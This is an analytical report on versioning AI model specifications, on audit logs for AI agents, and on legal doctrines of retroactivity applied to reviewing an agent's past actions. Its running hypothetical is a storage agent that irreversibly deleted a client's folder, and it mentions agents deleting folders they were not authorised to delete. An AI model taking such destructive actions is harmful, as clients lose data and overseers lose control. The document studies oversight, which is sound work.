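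Version names can be unreliable when nothing forces them to match the contents. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) examined 52,227 language models and found 148 different naming practices. Of the changes to the files that hold the models' weights, 40.87% appeared in neither the version name nor the documentation. Version numbers were also a poor guide to the kind of change. Major releases had more types of change than minor ones, 31 on average against 10, but the two did not differ significantly across nine categories of change. These open models came from thousands of uploaders with no common rules, so the 40.87% figure can't be applied to a few companies' specifications.

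Names are still useful, because a reader can't tell from two digests which text is older or where to find either. To make the text easier to find, Farley's draft has the issuer publish each policy at a web address that contains its digest. A record should include both the name and the digest. If they don't match, the digest identifies the text, and the reviewer should find out why the name is wrong.

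### What agent platforms record by default

Azarang's paper of August 2026 is also the best available measure of how far current practice is from such a record. It surveys the documentation of 47 platforms, of which 20 build and release software and 27 serve models or run agents. The second group includes Amazon Bedrock, Hugging Face and the platforms of OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the questions was whether a platform identifies an agent's whole configuration, meaning its code, model version, instructions, retrieval settings, tool definitions, runtime settings and environment. Azarang counted a record as a default if using the platform was enough to produce it, and as opt-in if the customer had to switch on a separate feature. The results for the 27 model and agent platforms were:

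| Record of the configuration | Default | Opt-in | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed names or version numbers, for all or most of it | 16 | 2 | 9 |
| Digest of the whole | 0 | 2 | 25 |

None of the 20 software-release platforms recorded such a digest either.

Azarang used Claude to grade every platform twice, the second time without access to the first grades, and then settled the disagreements. The survey stored a digest of each page consulted and the date, so anyone repeating it can tell whether a page has changed. On the digest question, the two rounds agreed for 23 of the 27 platforms. The first round was more generous on the other four, and the second round alone found no platform with a default. On named versions, the rounds agreed for 21 of the 27. Both rounds relied on language models reading vendors' documentation, so both could contain the same mistakes, and vendors may overstate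 how well their features work. Azarang therefore treats the 16 as an upper limit. The zero is firmer, though a single counterexample would overturn it.

Some of the 16 also record less than the word "version" suggests. On Vercel, a customer's team can change which model answers requests without creating a new deployment, so the same deployment can run different models at different times. Revisions on Google's Vertex AI are fixed, but they contain addresses of files whose contents can change. Dify lets users delete old versions. Anthropic's managed agents have one version number for the model, instructions, tools and skills together. This comes close to what a reviewer needs, but the number is a counter and can't be checked against the contents. OpenAI had scheduled its versioning of prompts and agents to shut down on 30 November 2026 and is leaving that record to customers, so a new survey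 might find 15 instead of 16.

The developer's specification isn't on Azarang's list of what makes up a configuration. That is reasonable for a survey of deployment, because customers don't deploy the specification. But even if a platform had a complete digest, a reviewer couldn't tell whether version A or version B was in force.

### How existing logs treat the policy version

Programs that enforce written rules have recorded rule versions for years. One of them, Open Policy Agent, answers requests by running access rules that an organisation has written as code. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* shows a sample entry for an approved request to read Bob's salary, which includes the revision of the rules at the time of evaluation. The revision is whatever text the organisation puts in the rules' manifest. Open Policy Agent uses a Git commit hash in one example, which is a digest, but it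 doesn't require a digest.

Open Policy Agent reached its answer by running the rules at the logged revision, so the revision explains the answer. In record 4127, by contrast, the storage agent didn't run version B, and its training had ended before version B existed. The digest in that record identifies a standard for judging the deletion, but doesn't explain why the agent deleted the folder.

*AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes a log format for AI systems, with separate records for a decision, the instruction that follows, its execution and the observed effect. By comparing the digests of the authorised and executed actions, a reviewer can detect, for example, that an agent had permission to delete one folder but deleted another. A decision record must state some policy basis and may include a digest of the policy, but the format doesn't require a fixed copy of the version in force. Abak warns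 that a reviewer who successfully recomputes the digests may therefore still be unable to re-evaluate the decision under the policy in force at the time.

*Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026) describes a system that computes a digest over the definitions of all the tools available to an agent. An operator can attach this digest to a run, and a reviewer could use it to establish what the deletion tool's definition contained on 10 June. In a test, the system detected all 1,470 alterations and raised no false alarms on 120 unaltered controls. Its seal covers a step's input but not metadata, so an operator who wanted to protect a specification digest would have to include it in a step's input.

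The Internet-Drafts vary more. Sahu's has no field for a policy version, although an operator could include a digest in the action's signed details. Sharif's has an optional policy identifier in records of decisions, but not in the separate records of an agent's tool use. Farley's comes closest to what a reviewer needs, with an optional policy digest, a public method for computing it and a way to publish the text. Under that draft, a digest whose method is secret is "an opaque label". *Compliance Receipts Profile* (Gomes Marques, 2026) builds on Farley's draft and makes the policy digest and the chain compulsory.

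| Design | Record of the policy version | Can a reviewer identify the exact text? |
|---|---|---|
| Open Policy Agent | Revision of the rules | If the organisation uses a digest as the revision |
| Abak | Stated basis, optional digest | If the operator supplies the digest |
| Syed and Silaghi | Digest of tool definitions | For the tools |
| Sahu | No field of its own | If the operator adds a digest |
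| Sharif | Optional identifier | No |
| Farley | Optional digest | If the issuer publishes the text |
| Gomes Marques | Compulsory digest | If the issuer publishes the text |

Farley requires software that checks a policy digest to compare it with the policy now in force, which would mislead a reviewer of past actions. A check on 1 August of an action from 10 June would compare version B with version C and report a mismatch, although version B was the right text for 10 June. The rule makes sense when an agent asks to use an old permission now. Farley already exempts reviews of old records from a similar limit on a record's age, and the digest rule needs the same exemption.

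The timing of the entry also matters, because an operator that fills in the version after the action can look at the result and choose the most convenient text. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), another Internet-Draft, requires the user to sign a record before the agent starts and publish it to an append-only log. The record contains a digest of the operator's instructions and a commitment to the state of the model, and a digest of the specification would fit in it too.

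### When a rule applied and when somebody recorded it

A developer's list of versions needs protection too, because somebody could edit an effective date after an incident. Database designers deal with this by storing both when each fact held in the world (valid time) and when the database recorded it (transaction time).

Suppose that the developer in the deletion case keeps a register to which employees can only add lines. On 20 July, one of them adds a line that moves the start of version C back to before the deletion:

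| Recorded on | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Version B applies from 1 June |
| 1 July | Version C applies from 1 July |
| 20 July | Correction: version C applies from 5 June |

The reviewer's query has two dates in it: which version applied on day *a*, according to the entries recorded by day *r*? Writing the answer as V(*a*, *r*), the register gives:

- V(10 June, 10 June) = B
- V(10 June, 2 July) = B
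- V(10 June, 1 August) = C

All three answers concern the same day and should agree, but the last one differs because of the entry made on 20 July, 40 days after the deletion. If the register had kept only one date per version, the employee would have replaced "1 July" with "5 June", and the reviewer on 1 August would have found version C in force on 10 June, with no sign of the change.

A log entry added late can still be accurate. OpenAI's release notes have no entry for the April 2025 Model Spec, and if OpenAI added one now, its effective date would be correct. Outside evidence can distinguish such an entry from one with a false date. The April version has its own dated web address, and people may have saved copies. In the invented case, the developer may have had a draft of version C on 5 June, but a draft that nobody outside the company could read was not a published version.

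The dates in the "Recorded on" column need outside timestamps as much as the business's log does, because an employee who can change the database's clock can give the correction of 20 July an earlier recording date.

### Repeal and annulment

When a developer withdraws a rule, a reviewer needs to know whether the rule stopped applying or never validly applied. This distinction comes from law, and Governatori and Rotolo (2010) represent it in formal logic in *Changing Legal Systems*. Abrogation, or repeal, ends a rule from some date onward and leaves its earlier effects in place. Annulment removes the rule from the start and, in principle, its past effects too.

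A specification can be repealed or annulled. Suppose an agent acted on 10 June, a reviewer concluded on 15 June that it had chosen badly under version B, and the developer withdrew version B on 1 July. If the withdrawal was a repeal, version B still applied on 10 June and the reviewer's conclusion stands. If it was an annulment, perhaps because an employee had published version B without approval, then version A was the last valid text on 10 June and the conclusion no longer has a basis.

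The register's two dates can represent either event. After an annulment on 1 July, V(10 June, 10 June) is still B, while V(10 June, 1 August) is A. The developer should add the annulment as a new line and keep the old one, because the business could read version B in June and may have relied on it. LegalRuleML, a standard format for legal rules from the industry body OASIS, similarly lets an author record separate periods for when a rule is in force and when it has effect.

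Changelogs for model specifications don't explicitly distinguish repeal from annulment. When OpenAI removed guidance for older models in August 2026, it called the guidance outdated, which suggests a repeal because the word implies that the guidance was once good. If a note listed a passage only as "removed", a reviewer couldn't tell which was meant. Even an explicit annulment would establish only what the developer now wants the past rule to have been. Whether a reviewer should judge a past action by that rule is a question of fairness.

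### What a valid record leaves open

The business could sign a false record. Abak and Seyedkazemi Ardebili point out that someone who controls the signing key can produce a false account that passes every check, and the timestamp would then prove only that the false account existed by midnight. The business could also leave an action out, and the chain would not reveal the omission because it only reveals the removal of a record that was already in it. Logs can also be incomplete by accident. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system captured every expected model call and every expected tool call on one common protocol, but completeness averaged only 65% across all the kinds of evidence that each test scenario was supposed to produce.

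Even a true and complete record doesn't show that the model was trained on the text the record identifies. A developer could provide some evidence about training by publishing a timestamped cryptographic digest of the internal documents it used on the day it releases a snapshot. It wouldn't have to reveal the documents unless a dispute arose, and it couldn't then substitute a more lenient set. But outsiders would still have to take the developer's word that it had trained the model on those documents.

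If the business had put version B into the agent's runtime instructions, the digest of those instructions would help show that the agent had received the text. The digest wouldn't show that the model had understood it, given it any weight or followed it.

Nor can a digest establish that version B is the right standard, since that depends partly on the purpose of the review.

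## Why does the law avoid judging past acts by later rules, and do its reasons apply to AI agents?

With complete logs, the reviewer can establish that version B was in force on 10 June, but must still decide whether to judge the deletion by version B, which preferred reversible actions, or by version C, which appeared three weeks later and required confirmation. Ius et Iustitium's *The Moral Rule Against Retroactivity* traces the usual legal answer to a Roman imperial ruling in Justinian's *Codex*, under which laws govern future cases and not past acts, unless the lawmaker expressly provides for cases still pending.

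Legal rules on retroactive application offer an analogy for reviewing an AI agent's past actions. Legislatures did not write them for model specifications, and they do not bind a company that applies its own specification to its own model. The analogy's value depends on whether the reasons behind the rules apply to the parties to a review.

### The ban in criminal law

The US Constitution forbids Congress and the states to pass ex post facto laws, meaning laws made "after the fact". The Supreme Court's first and, according to an essay from the Heritage Foundation, most enduring statement on the scope of this ban came in 1798, in a dispute over a will. A Connecticut probate court had refused to record the will, the state legislature ordered a new hearing, and the court then approved it. Calder and his wife, who stood to inherit if the will failed, argued that the legislature's order was an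 ex post facto law. Chase, in *Calder v. Bull*, rejected the argument because the ban covers only laws that punish, and he sorted those into four categories:

| Chase's category | Nearest equivalent in the review of an agent |
|---|---|
| A law that makes an innocent past act criminal and punishes it | Penalising the 10 June deletion as a violation of version C |
| A law that makes a crime greater than it was when committed | Reclassifying poor judgement under version B as a serious breach |
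| A law that increases the punishment | Cutting off a customer for something that earned a warning at the time |
| A law that lets a court convict on less or different evidence | Accepting a version's name as proof when the old procedure required a digest |

The equivalents are analogies and have no legal force. Chase left laws that soften criminal punishment outside the ban on ex post facto laws. He also left out civil laws that take away an existing right, although he thought them "generally unjust".

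Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights similarly bars courts from convicting anyone of an act that was not a criminal offence when they committed it, or imposing a heavier penalty than the one that applied then. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), this ban is unconditional where the later law is harsher, and states may not suspend it even in wartime. The ban is also narrow. The Court has held that it does not cover breaches of military discipline or a university student's disciplinary offence.

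A developer's review of its own model is even further from criminal law. The constitutional ban on retroactive criminal laws would apply if California passed a criminal statute in response to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and prosecuted somebody at OpenAI under it for the attack, but not if OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec afterward and judged its agents' earlier actions by the new text. A private body can still write the same principle into its own rules, as anti-doping authorities have done.

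An agent's task can also span a change of version. In a comparable criminal case, the European Court allowed Czech courts to treat a long series of abusive acts as one continuing offence under a law that took effect partway through. It did so because the earlier acts were already punishable under the old law and the penalty was no heavier than separate assessments would have produced. If an agent deleted one folder a day from 28 June to 3 July, a reviewer following that reasoning could apply version C to the whole series only if the June deletions had also broken version B. Version B states only a preference, so the reviewer should judge the June and July deletions separately.

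### The test in civil law

Civil law, which covers compensation, contracts and other disputes where nobody faces punishment, allows later rules to apply to past acts more readily than criminal law does. New York, for example, let people sue over child abuse after the original time limit for suing had passed. Courts mostly have to decide what to do when a legislature has not made clear whether a new law applies to past acts.

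The leading American decision on retroactive laws is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Landgraf v. USI Film Products et al* (1994). The trial court found that a co-worker had sexually harassed Landgraf, but not severely enough to justify her resignation, and the law at the time did not let it award her damages. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 then created a right to damages, but the Supreme Court refused to apply it to her case. As *Retroactivity of Legislation (Update)* explains, the Court presumed that a statute does not apply to past acts unless Congress clearly intends it to, and kept to that presumption even though Congress had passed the Act to restore rights that earlier decisions had narrowed.

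A new provision is retroactive if it attaches new legal consequences to events completed before its enactment. The U.S. Supreme Court (1999) later called this test a "commonsense, functional judgment" and found that new limits on lawyers' fees would be retroactive in some parts of one case but not in others.

For the deletion, the result of the test depends on how the finding is used. If a finding under version C makes the business owe money or lose access to the model, it attaches a new consequence to a completed event. If the developer uses version C to decide how to retrain the model, it changes what the model does after 1 August, and the test does not rule this out.

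In *Retroactive Law*, Waldron (2004) distinguishes laws that treat a past act as though the new rule had already been in force from laws that attach a consequence to the act from now on. A reviewer whose finding states that the agent "violated version C on 10 June" treats version C as though it had been in force that day. The reviewer could more accurately write that the agent did something on 10 June that version C now forbids, and restrict its access to files from today.

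### When the later rule is softer

Many legal systems also require courts to apply a later criminal law if it is more lenient than the one in force at the time of the act. Lawyers call this principle lex mitior.

In *Scoppola v Italy (No 2)* in 2009, the European Court of Human Rights adopted the rule that if the law changes between an offence and the final judgment, courts must apply the version most lenient to the defendant. Scoppola murdered his wife in September 1999, when the penalty was life imprisonment. A law that came into force that December let defendants accept a shortened trial with a maximum sentence of 30 years, and Scoppola accepted in February 2000. On 24 November, a judge sentenced him to 30 years, and the government issued a decree that restored life imprisonment for such cases. An appeal court applied the decree to him in 2002.

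The European Court reinstated the 30-year sentence. It held that if the law changes between the act and the final judgment, a court must apply whichever law is most favourable to the defendant. Otherwise, it reasoned, courts would go on imposing penalties that the state and the community "now consider excessive". In Scoppola's case, the most favourable law took effect after the murder and was no longer in force when the appeal court sentenced him. By the same logic, an agent could benefit from a lenient version that the developer published after the act and withdrew before the review.

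The judges disagreed about how fundamental this principle is. In a dissent published with the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Scoppola v. Italy (No. 2)* (2009), six judges agreed that Scoppola was treated unfairly but rejected the new reading of Article 7. They called the ban on retroactive punishment a condition of freedom, but considered the rule that defendants benefit from a later, more lenient law "a different kind of norm", which a state may choose as a matter of policy. By their reasoning, a reviewer who denies an agent the benefit of a softer rule does not commit the same wrong as one who applies a harsher rule retroactively.

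According to a concurring opinion, Scoppola's trial began at 10.19 a.m. and the official gazette published the decree that afternoon, so in all probability nobody could have known of the decree when the judge passed sentence. A changelog that gives only the date of each version could not settle a case like this.

Now suppose that version C had permitted agents to delete files without confirmation. The agent would then have chosen badly under version B but done nothing wrong under version C. On the reasoning in Scoppola's case, a reviewer deciding on blame or a penalty would apply version C, because the developer no longer thinks such deletions deserve criticism.

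The reviewer would first have to find out why the developer relaxed the rule. In a 2022 case before the European Court, Danish courts had convicted a man of entering a conflict zone, although the government had lifted the ban on entry by the time of the judgment. The European Court accepted the conviction because the government had lifted the ban only after conditions in the zone changed, and that change had no bearing on his guilt. The developer might have relaxed its rule because storage providers began keeping deleted files for 30 days. That would not excuse a deletion on 10 June, when deletion was still permanent.

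The European Court decides which law is more lenient by comparing how each would treat the particular defendant, and the reviewer likewise can't rely on a general comparison of the texts. If version C dropped the need for confirmation but required agents to report every deletion, it would be more lenient towards an agent that had reported its deletions and possibly harsher towards one that had not. The principle does not cover procedural rules, such as time limits for prosecution, as the Court confirmed in *Previti v Italy*. It concerns punishment, so it gives the reviewer no reason to cancel any compensation owed to the client.

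### The reasons behind the ban

Fair notice is the most familiar reason. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist whom Waldron quotes, argued that a person cannot foresee that an innocent act will later become a crime, and "had therefore no cause to abstain from it". Blackstone thought retroactive laws even more unreasonable than the emperor Caligula's trick of posting laws in small writing high on a pillar, where people could still have read them with effort.

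Waldron gives a modern example, the Australian government's 2002 proposal to make it a crime to send hoax material through the post, with effect from the previous October. A prankster who had sent fake anthrax in the meantime knew that it was wrong, but the best legal advice would have been that it was lawful. Waldron has little sympathy for the prankster but still considers the law unfair.

Notice also lets people plan. Kahan, in *Some Realism About Retroactive Criminal Lawmaking*, summarises the standard view that notice supports autonomy, because people who know the rules can decide what to risk. This reason is weaker in civil law. The ALRC (2016), Australia's law reform commission, points out that laws that apply only to future acts also upset people's plans, and that it may not be rational to expect the law never to change.

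The ban also restrains rule-makers. Chase traced it to Britain's bills of attainder, acts of Parliament that condemned particular people. Some declared an act treason after the fact, and others accepted one witness where the law required two. He thought "ambition, or personal resentment and vindictive malice" drove most supporters of such bills. A lawmaker writing only for the future finds it harder to single out an enemy, because the rule may later apply to anyone, including the lawmaker's friends. Kahan adds that the ban keeps officials from punishing conduct they condemn but no existing law prohibits.

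Waldron thinks notice is only part of the objection. When somebody may have committed a crime, the suspect seeks legal advice and notes the names of witnesses, and the police secure evidence. If the act becomes a crime only later, nobody will have done these things. In the deletion case, the business had little reason on 10 June to record whether an employee would have approved the deletion, because no rule required confirmation. By the time version C made that question decisive, the employee might no longer remember.

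### Fuller's case for some retroactive laws

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller describes an inept king called Rex who fails to make law in eight ways, which *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists. One is abusing retroactive legislation. Others include keeping rules from the people they bind, demanding conduct they are incapable of, changing the rules too often for anyone to follow, and administering them differently from how he announced them.

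*Beyond Preferences* (2026) uses Fuller's principles to help assess whether a set of rules for an AI model is general, clear and coherent. A reader can check these three qualities in a single version, but has to compare versions to detect retroactivity or constant change. A specification could therefore be clear every day of the year and still fail in these two ways, as Rex's laws did.

Fuller accepted some retroactive laws. *Judicial Review of Retroactive Rulemaking* quotes him as writing that when things go wrong, "we sometimes have to stop and turn about and pick up the pieces". A specification could also need retroactive correction. Suppose a publishing error removed a line from version B, so that for two days it forbade storage agents to move any file. Every storage agent that did its ordinary work in that time would have broken the rule. Correcting the text retroactively would clear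 them all without upsetting anyone's reasonable plans.

Retroactive laws can also protect a rule-maker's friends. In 2003, New Zealand's Parliament rescued Harry Duynhoven, a government minister who had reacquired Dutch citizenship without realising that doing so vacated his seat under electoral law. The government suspended the provision and backdated the suspension by about a year, despite furious opposition. Waldron uses the case to argue that a retroactive law still needs justifying when it confers a benefit.

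*Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958) gives a far worse example. In 1934, after more than seventy Nazis were killed in a party purge, Hitler had his cabinet pass a law declaring the killings lawful. Fuller warned that the threat of such statutes "robs every law on the books of some of its significance". He imagined a monarch who lets his country live in anarchy, then legalises everything that has happened so far and promises to do so again every six months. This monarch has not created a legal system, and a developer would be in a similar position if it regularly rewrote its specification to match whatever its models had been doing. Readers of version B could then never be sure that violating it would still count as a breach after the next revision.

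### How the reasons apply to each party

Notice helps the model less than it helps any other party. The model finished training before version B appeared, so if notice to the model were decisive, the reviewer would have to use version A. But a model may detect a danger that no rule mentions. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained on a single general principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity, detected harmfulness better than one trained on human feedback, although more specific principles allowed finer control.

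Being able to plan around the rules also matters little for such a model, since it cannot decline the job or buy insurance when it dislikes them. Restraining rule-makers does not protect it further, because the developer can retrain or retire it without citing any rule. If an agent reads its rules while it works, however, the reviewer could fairly ask why it had not followed a version it had received.

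The developer wrote all three versions, so it can hardly complain that it had no way to find out what they contained. But on 10 June it may not have known that agents needed a confirmation rule, and it may have learned this only from the client's loss. The developer also has to plan. If its old snapshots were judged under every later version, it could never finish training a compliant model, and it would have a reason to keep new rules vague or unpublished.

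Restraint mostly limits the developer, because the developer writes the rules. After the loss, it could write a version C that makes the business responsible for switching on confirmations, or a permissive version C that excuses its own model. Chase listed a law that makes a man "a judge in his own cause" among those no people would reasonably let a legislature pass. A developer that rewrites the standard and then reviews its own model is close to being such a judge. When a regulator reviews the act, restraint can also protect the developer, because the regulator should not be free to pick the harshest version in the archive.

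All three reasons apply to the business that deployed the agent. It could read version B from 1 June but could not have read version C. If it had, it could have required an employee to approve each deletion or blocked the agent's access to the client's archive. It also has no vote on the developer's revisions. Its case for protection is weaker than a citizen's in one respect, because it can negotiate contract terms or choose another supplier.

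Notice to the business is a matter of degree. A business can miss a new rule that the developer publishes without an announcement, and it can learn of a rule before it takes effect. The ALRC lists prior announcement as one accepted justification for backdating a law, most often in taxation, provided that the law applies only from the date of the announcement. If the developer had announced the text of version C on 5 June, the business would have had fair warning by 10 June, although the rule was not yet in force.

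The client could favor either version. If version C is stricter, it supports a claim for compensation, so the client may want the later rule. Landgraf, who was also the person harmed, wanted the later rule too, but the presumption against retroactivity prevented her from recovering the damages that the new law would have allowed. If version C is more lenient, the client may want version B, perhaps because they read it before handing over the archive and decided not to keep other copies.

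The criminal ban does not protect the client from a softer rule, because Chase excluded laws that soften the criminal law from it. Double Aspect's *Looking Back* (2013), a blog post on a judge's decision to apply a new criminal law to an earlier act, objects that doing so can be unfair to the victim, even though the victim is not a party to the trial. But the post also offers an argument for the decision, which is that the new law was meant to cure a failure of the rule of law itself. A reviewer could use a softer version to assign blame and still use version B to decide what the business owes the client.

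### How far the analogy holds

A sceptic can argue that the law's concern with retroactivity is misplaced here. The ban on retroactive punishment protects people from a state that can imprison them, whereas a model does not read the published text and decide whether to risk a penalty. The developer wrote the rule and is often the party under review, so judging it by its own latest standard does not subject it to someone else's power. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) raises a deeper difficulty by arguing that the public does not recognise companies' authority to set such rules. It proposes rules that public bodies adopt, explain and amend through public procedures. Until such rules exist, a reviewer may doubt whether breaking a company's text is wrong at all, whichever version applies.

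Many reviews also do not involve punishment. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which argues that AI systems should follow the law, expects developers to update their tests regularly as the law changes. Updating tests this way makes sense when the purpose of a review is to repair a model or decide how far to trust it.

These objections hold for the model and for reviews aimed at repair. They are much weaker when money or blame is at stake, because the business and the client read the published text, or could have, and made decisions based on it. A firm that loses a contract over a rule it could not have known is no better off because the state wasn't involved. The developer's authorship of the rules makes restraint more necessary, although the sceptic treats it as a reason to relax, because the developer can write a rule about its own conduct and then apply it to a customer,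 which few legislatures can do.

A reviewer who may choose which of the three versions to apply can choose the verdict. A developer reviewing itself could pick version A, which the deletion did not breach, while a rival or an angry client could pick version C, which the deletion plainly violated, and each could claim to have chosen on principle.

Some differences between texts don't create this freedom. *Operational Identity* (2026) considers a reporting rule that reviewers use to judge a filing submitted by an AI-enabled agent. One revision renumbers the sections and another rewords a sentence for clarity, but both preserve the rule's content. If reviewers identify the rule by its content, all three texts state the same rule, and the choice among them cannot change the verdict. Reviewers can still disagree about whether the filing complied, as long as they have settled which rule they are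 discussing.

Where the content does change, choosing the version before anyone looks at the evidence would remove most of the reviewer's freedom. This does not by itself favour version B, because a standing rule to use the trained version would limit the reviewer just as much. When the review concerns blame or compensation, the reason to prefer version B is that the business and the client could both have read it before 10 June.

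## How do other bodies that often revise their rules choose the version?

A reviewer who wants to choose the version before looking at the evidence needs a standing rule. Courts, sports bodies and regulators that work with frequently revised texts have written such rules or developed a practice. Their answers are again analogies when applied to the deletion of 10 June.

### The US Sentencing Guidelines

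The federal Sentencing Guidelines recommend a range of prison terms based on the seriousness of the offence and the offender's criminal history. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, an independent agency in the judicial branch, revises them on a yearly cycle. It generally submits changes to Congress by 1 May, and they take effect on 1 November unless Congress intervenes (*Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines*, 2026). Years can pass between a crime and the sentence, so a judge may have several editions to choose from.

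Under section 1B1.11 of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Annotated 2025 Chapter 1* (2025), judges must use "the Guidelines Manual in effect on the date that the defendant is sentenced", as Congress requires by statute. If that would violate the constitutional ban on retroactive punishment, they must use the manual in effect on the date of the offence.

A reviewer following section 1B1.11 on 1 August would start with version C, find that it treats the deletion more harshly than version B did, and apply version B instead. The reviewer would not consider version A, because under the section they compare only the text in force when the act occurred with the text in force when it is judged.

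In *Peugh v. United States* (2013, reproduced by FindLaw), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a judge violates the constitutional ban by using a newer manual that recommends a higher range than the one in effect at the time of the crime. Marvin Peugh committed bank fraud in 1999 and 2000, when the 1998 manual applied and gave a range of 30 to 37 months. The judge instead used the 2009 manual, in effect at sentencing, which gave 70 to 87 months. He sentenced Peugh to 70 months, 33 more than the top of the older range.

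The majority held that an increase in the Guidelines range created enough risk of a longer sentence to violate the Constitution. The government had argued that a new edition could not count as a harsher law because the Guidelines were only advisory. The majority replied that a judge must still calculate the range first and explain any departure from it, and that appeal courts use it as a benchmark. Since 2007, judges had gone outside the range without a government request in fewer than a fifth of cases. According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Thomas pointed out in dissent that the statutory maximum sentence had never changed.

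This exchange is relevant to specifications because they also consist largely of guidance. Version C could influence even a reviewer who claims to have consulted it only as background. A reviewer who starts by asking whether the agent got confirmation, and then looks for excuses, will probably reach a harsher verdict than one who starts by asking whether it had a reversible option. The majority allowed judges to cite the newer manual as one reason for departing from the older one. Similarly, the reviewer could start from version B and mention version C as evidence of how seriously the developer now takes deletion, provided the reviewer explains in the report how much weight that evidence received.

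### Why a judge may not mix editions

Section 1B1.11 also requires judges to apply a manual "in its entirety". The Commission illustrates this with a defendant who committed an antitrust offence in November 1989 and is sentenced in December 1992. Between those dates, the Commission raised the offence level for antitrust crimes and, separately, lowered one of the ranges in the table that converts levels into months.

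| Offence level | Conversion table | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 8, from the 1989 manual | 1989 | 2–8 months |
| 9, from the 1992 manual | 1992 | 4–10 months |
| 8, from the 1989 manual | 1992 | 0–6 months |

The last row shows the forbidden mixture, which combines the lower offence level with the lower range and gives the defendant a better result than either manual provides. The Commission cites an appeal court's conclusion that each version should apply as a "cohesive and integrated whole". Judges use a table to convert an offence level into months, so combining a level from one edition with a table from another produces a penalty that the Commission never adopted.

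The same thing can happen with a specification. Suppose version C replaced the preference for reversible actions with the confirmation rule instead of adding the rule to it. Version B would then protect the client by making the agent look for a safer option, and version C by making it ask. The agent of 10 June did neither. A reviewer who mixed the two versions would be applying a specification that nobody had published. A lenient reviewer could rely on version B having no confirmation rule and version C having no preference for reversible actions, and conclude that the agent had done nothing wrong, while a hostile one could combine the two duties and fault it twice.

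With a long specification, the ban matters mainly for passages that work together. A reviewer who applies version B to a deletion can ignore later changes to the guidance on poetry, but not a change in the ranking of instructions, because that can affect how every other rule applies.

### Clarifying and substantive amendments

Judges who use an older manual must still consider later amendments "to the extent that such amendments are clarifying rather than substantive changes". A clarifying amendment states what the rule already meant, so applying it does not in principle mix two sets of rules.

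Section 1B1.11 does not define the difference between clarifying and substantive amendments. Federal appeal courts have commonly considered whether the Commission called the amendment a clarification, whether it changed the guideline itself or only the commentary, and whether it resolved a real ambiguity in the old wording. They don't treat the Commission's label as decisive. For example, if an amendment contradicts how courts had already read the old text, that is a reason to regard it as substantive.

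By these criteria, version C is substantive. Version B stated a preference that other aims could outweigh, and it cannot reasonably be read to require confirmation before every deletion. Calling version C a clarification would not change that. If version C had instead specified that emptying a recycle bin counts as an irreversible action, it would have settled a question that version B left open, and a reviewer could use it when applying version B. The legal test was developed for an agency that is not itself judged under its guidelines. A developer has more to gain from calling a change a clarification, so its label deserves less weight.

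### Series of acts and closed cases

Under Section 1B1.11, if an offender commits one crime before a revision and another after it, the judge applies the revised manual to both, even if it increases the penalty for the first. The Commission reasons that the offender completed the second crime after the new manual took effect. If the older manual governed, somebody convicted of both crimes could face a lower range than somebody convicted only of the second. Under this rule, a judge also never has to compare more than two manuals, however many editions appeared during a long series of crimes.

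If an agent deletes one folder a day from 28 June to 3 July, the Guidelines' approach points to version C for the whole series, whereas the European Court's reasoning in the Czech case led to separate assessments. The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because the Guidelines only help set the sentence after a conviction under a criminal statute. A reviewer could combine them by using version B to decide whether each June deletion was a breach, and version C to choose a single response to the whole series.

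The Commission also has a procedure for closed cases. When it lowers a range, prisoners sentenced under the old one can benefit only if the Commission has put the amendment on a list, and even then the judge may refuse. In choosing amendments for the list, the Commission considered their purpose, the size of the change and the difficulty of recalculating old sentences. A developer could similarly state, whenever it relaxes a rule, whether reviewers may reopen earlier findings. Otherwise, a developer that revises its specification every few months could face a steady stream of requests to reopen them.

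The Commission also measures how a revision would have affected past cases. Its *2026 Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines, Policy Statements, and Official Commentary* (2026) simplified the rules for offenders convicted on several counts. The Commission estimated that 93% of the nearly 11,000 such cases from the 2024 fiscal year would have had the same sentence under the new rules, and that the average sentence would have fallen only from 99.5 to 98.9 months. Sentences would still have changed in roughly 770 cases. OpenAI's published scores lack this comparison, since they cover only old models on new text. A developer could judge a sample of logged agent actions under both the current and the proposed text, then publish the number of verdicts that differ. Reviewers would then know for which revisions the choice of version matters.

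### The World Anti-Doping Code

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets the rules on banned substances for athletes in most international sports. It usually issues a new version of its Code every six years, according to Sport Integrity Australia's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards*. WADA approved the next version on 5 December 2025, to apply from 1 January 2027, giving athletes almost thirteen months to read it. Doping cases can take years to emerge, and panels regularly hear cases about conduct that took place under an earlier Code.

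Article 27 of the Code sets which version anti-doping panels must use, and national bodies carry its terms into their own rules. New Zealand's version, the Sport Integrity Commission's *19. Commencement, Transitional Provisions, Validity*, has applied since January 2025. For a violation before that date, a panel must use "the substantive anti-doping rules in effect at the time", unless it decides that the more lenient rule principle applies. The corresponding text for 2027, the Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 23*, keeps both the rule and the exception. A panel that hears a case in 2028 about a test in November 2026 will therefore begin with the 2026 rules.

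American judges apply the new text unless it is harsher, while anti-doping panels apply the old text unless the new one is more lenient. When one text is plainly harsher, both usually end up applying the more lenient one. The default matters when neither is plainly harsher. For example, if version C replaced the preference for reversible actions with a confirmation rule, it would be stricter for an agent that never asked for confirmation and more lenient for one that asked but ignored a safer option. A reviewer who could not decide which text was harsher overall would apply version C under the American approach and version B under the anti-doping one. The anti-doping default suits specifications better, because the people affected could read version B when the agent acted.

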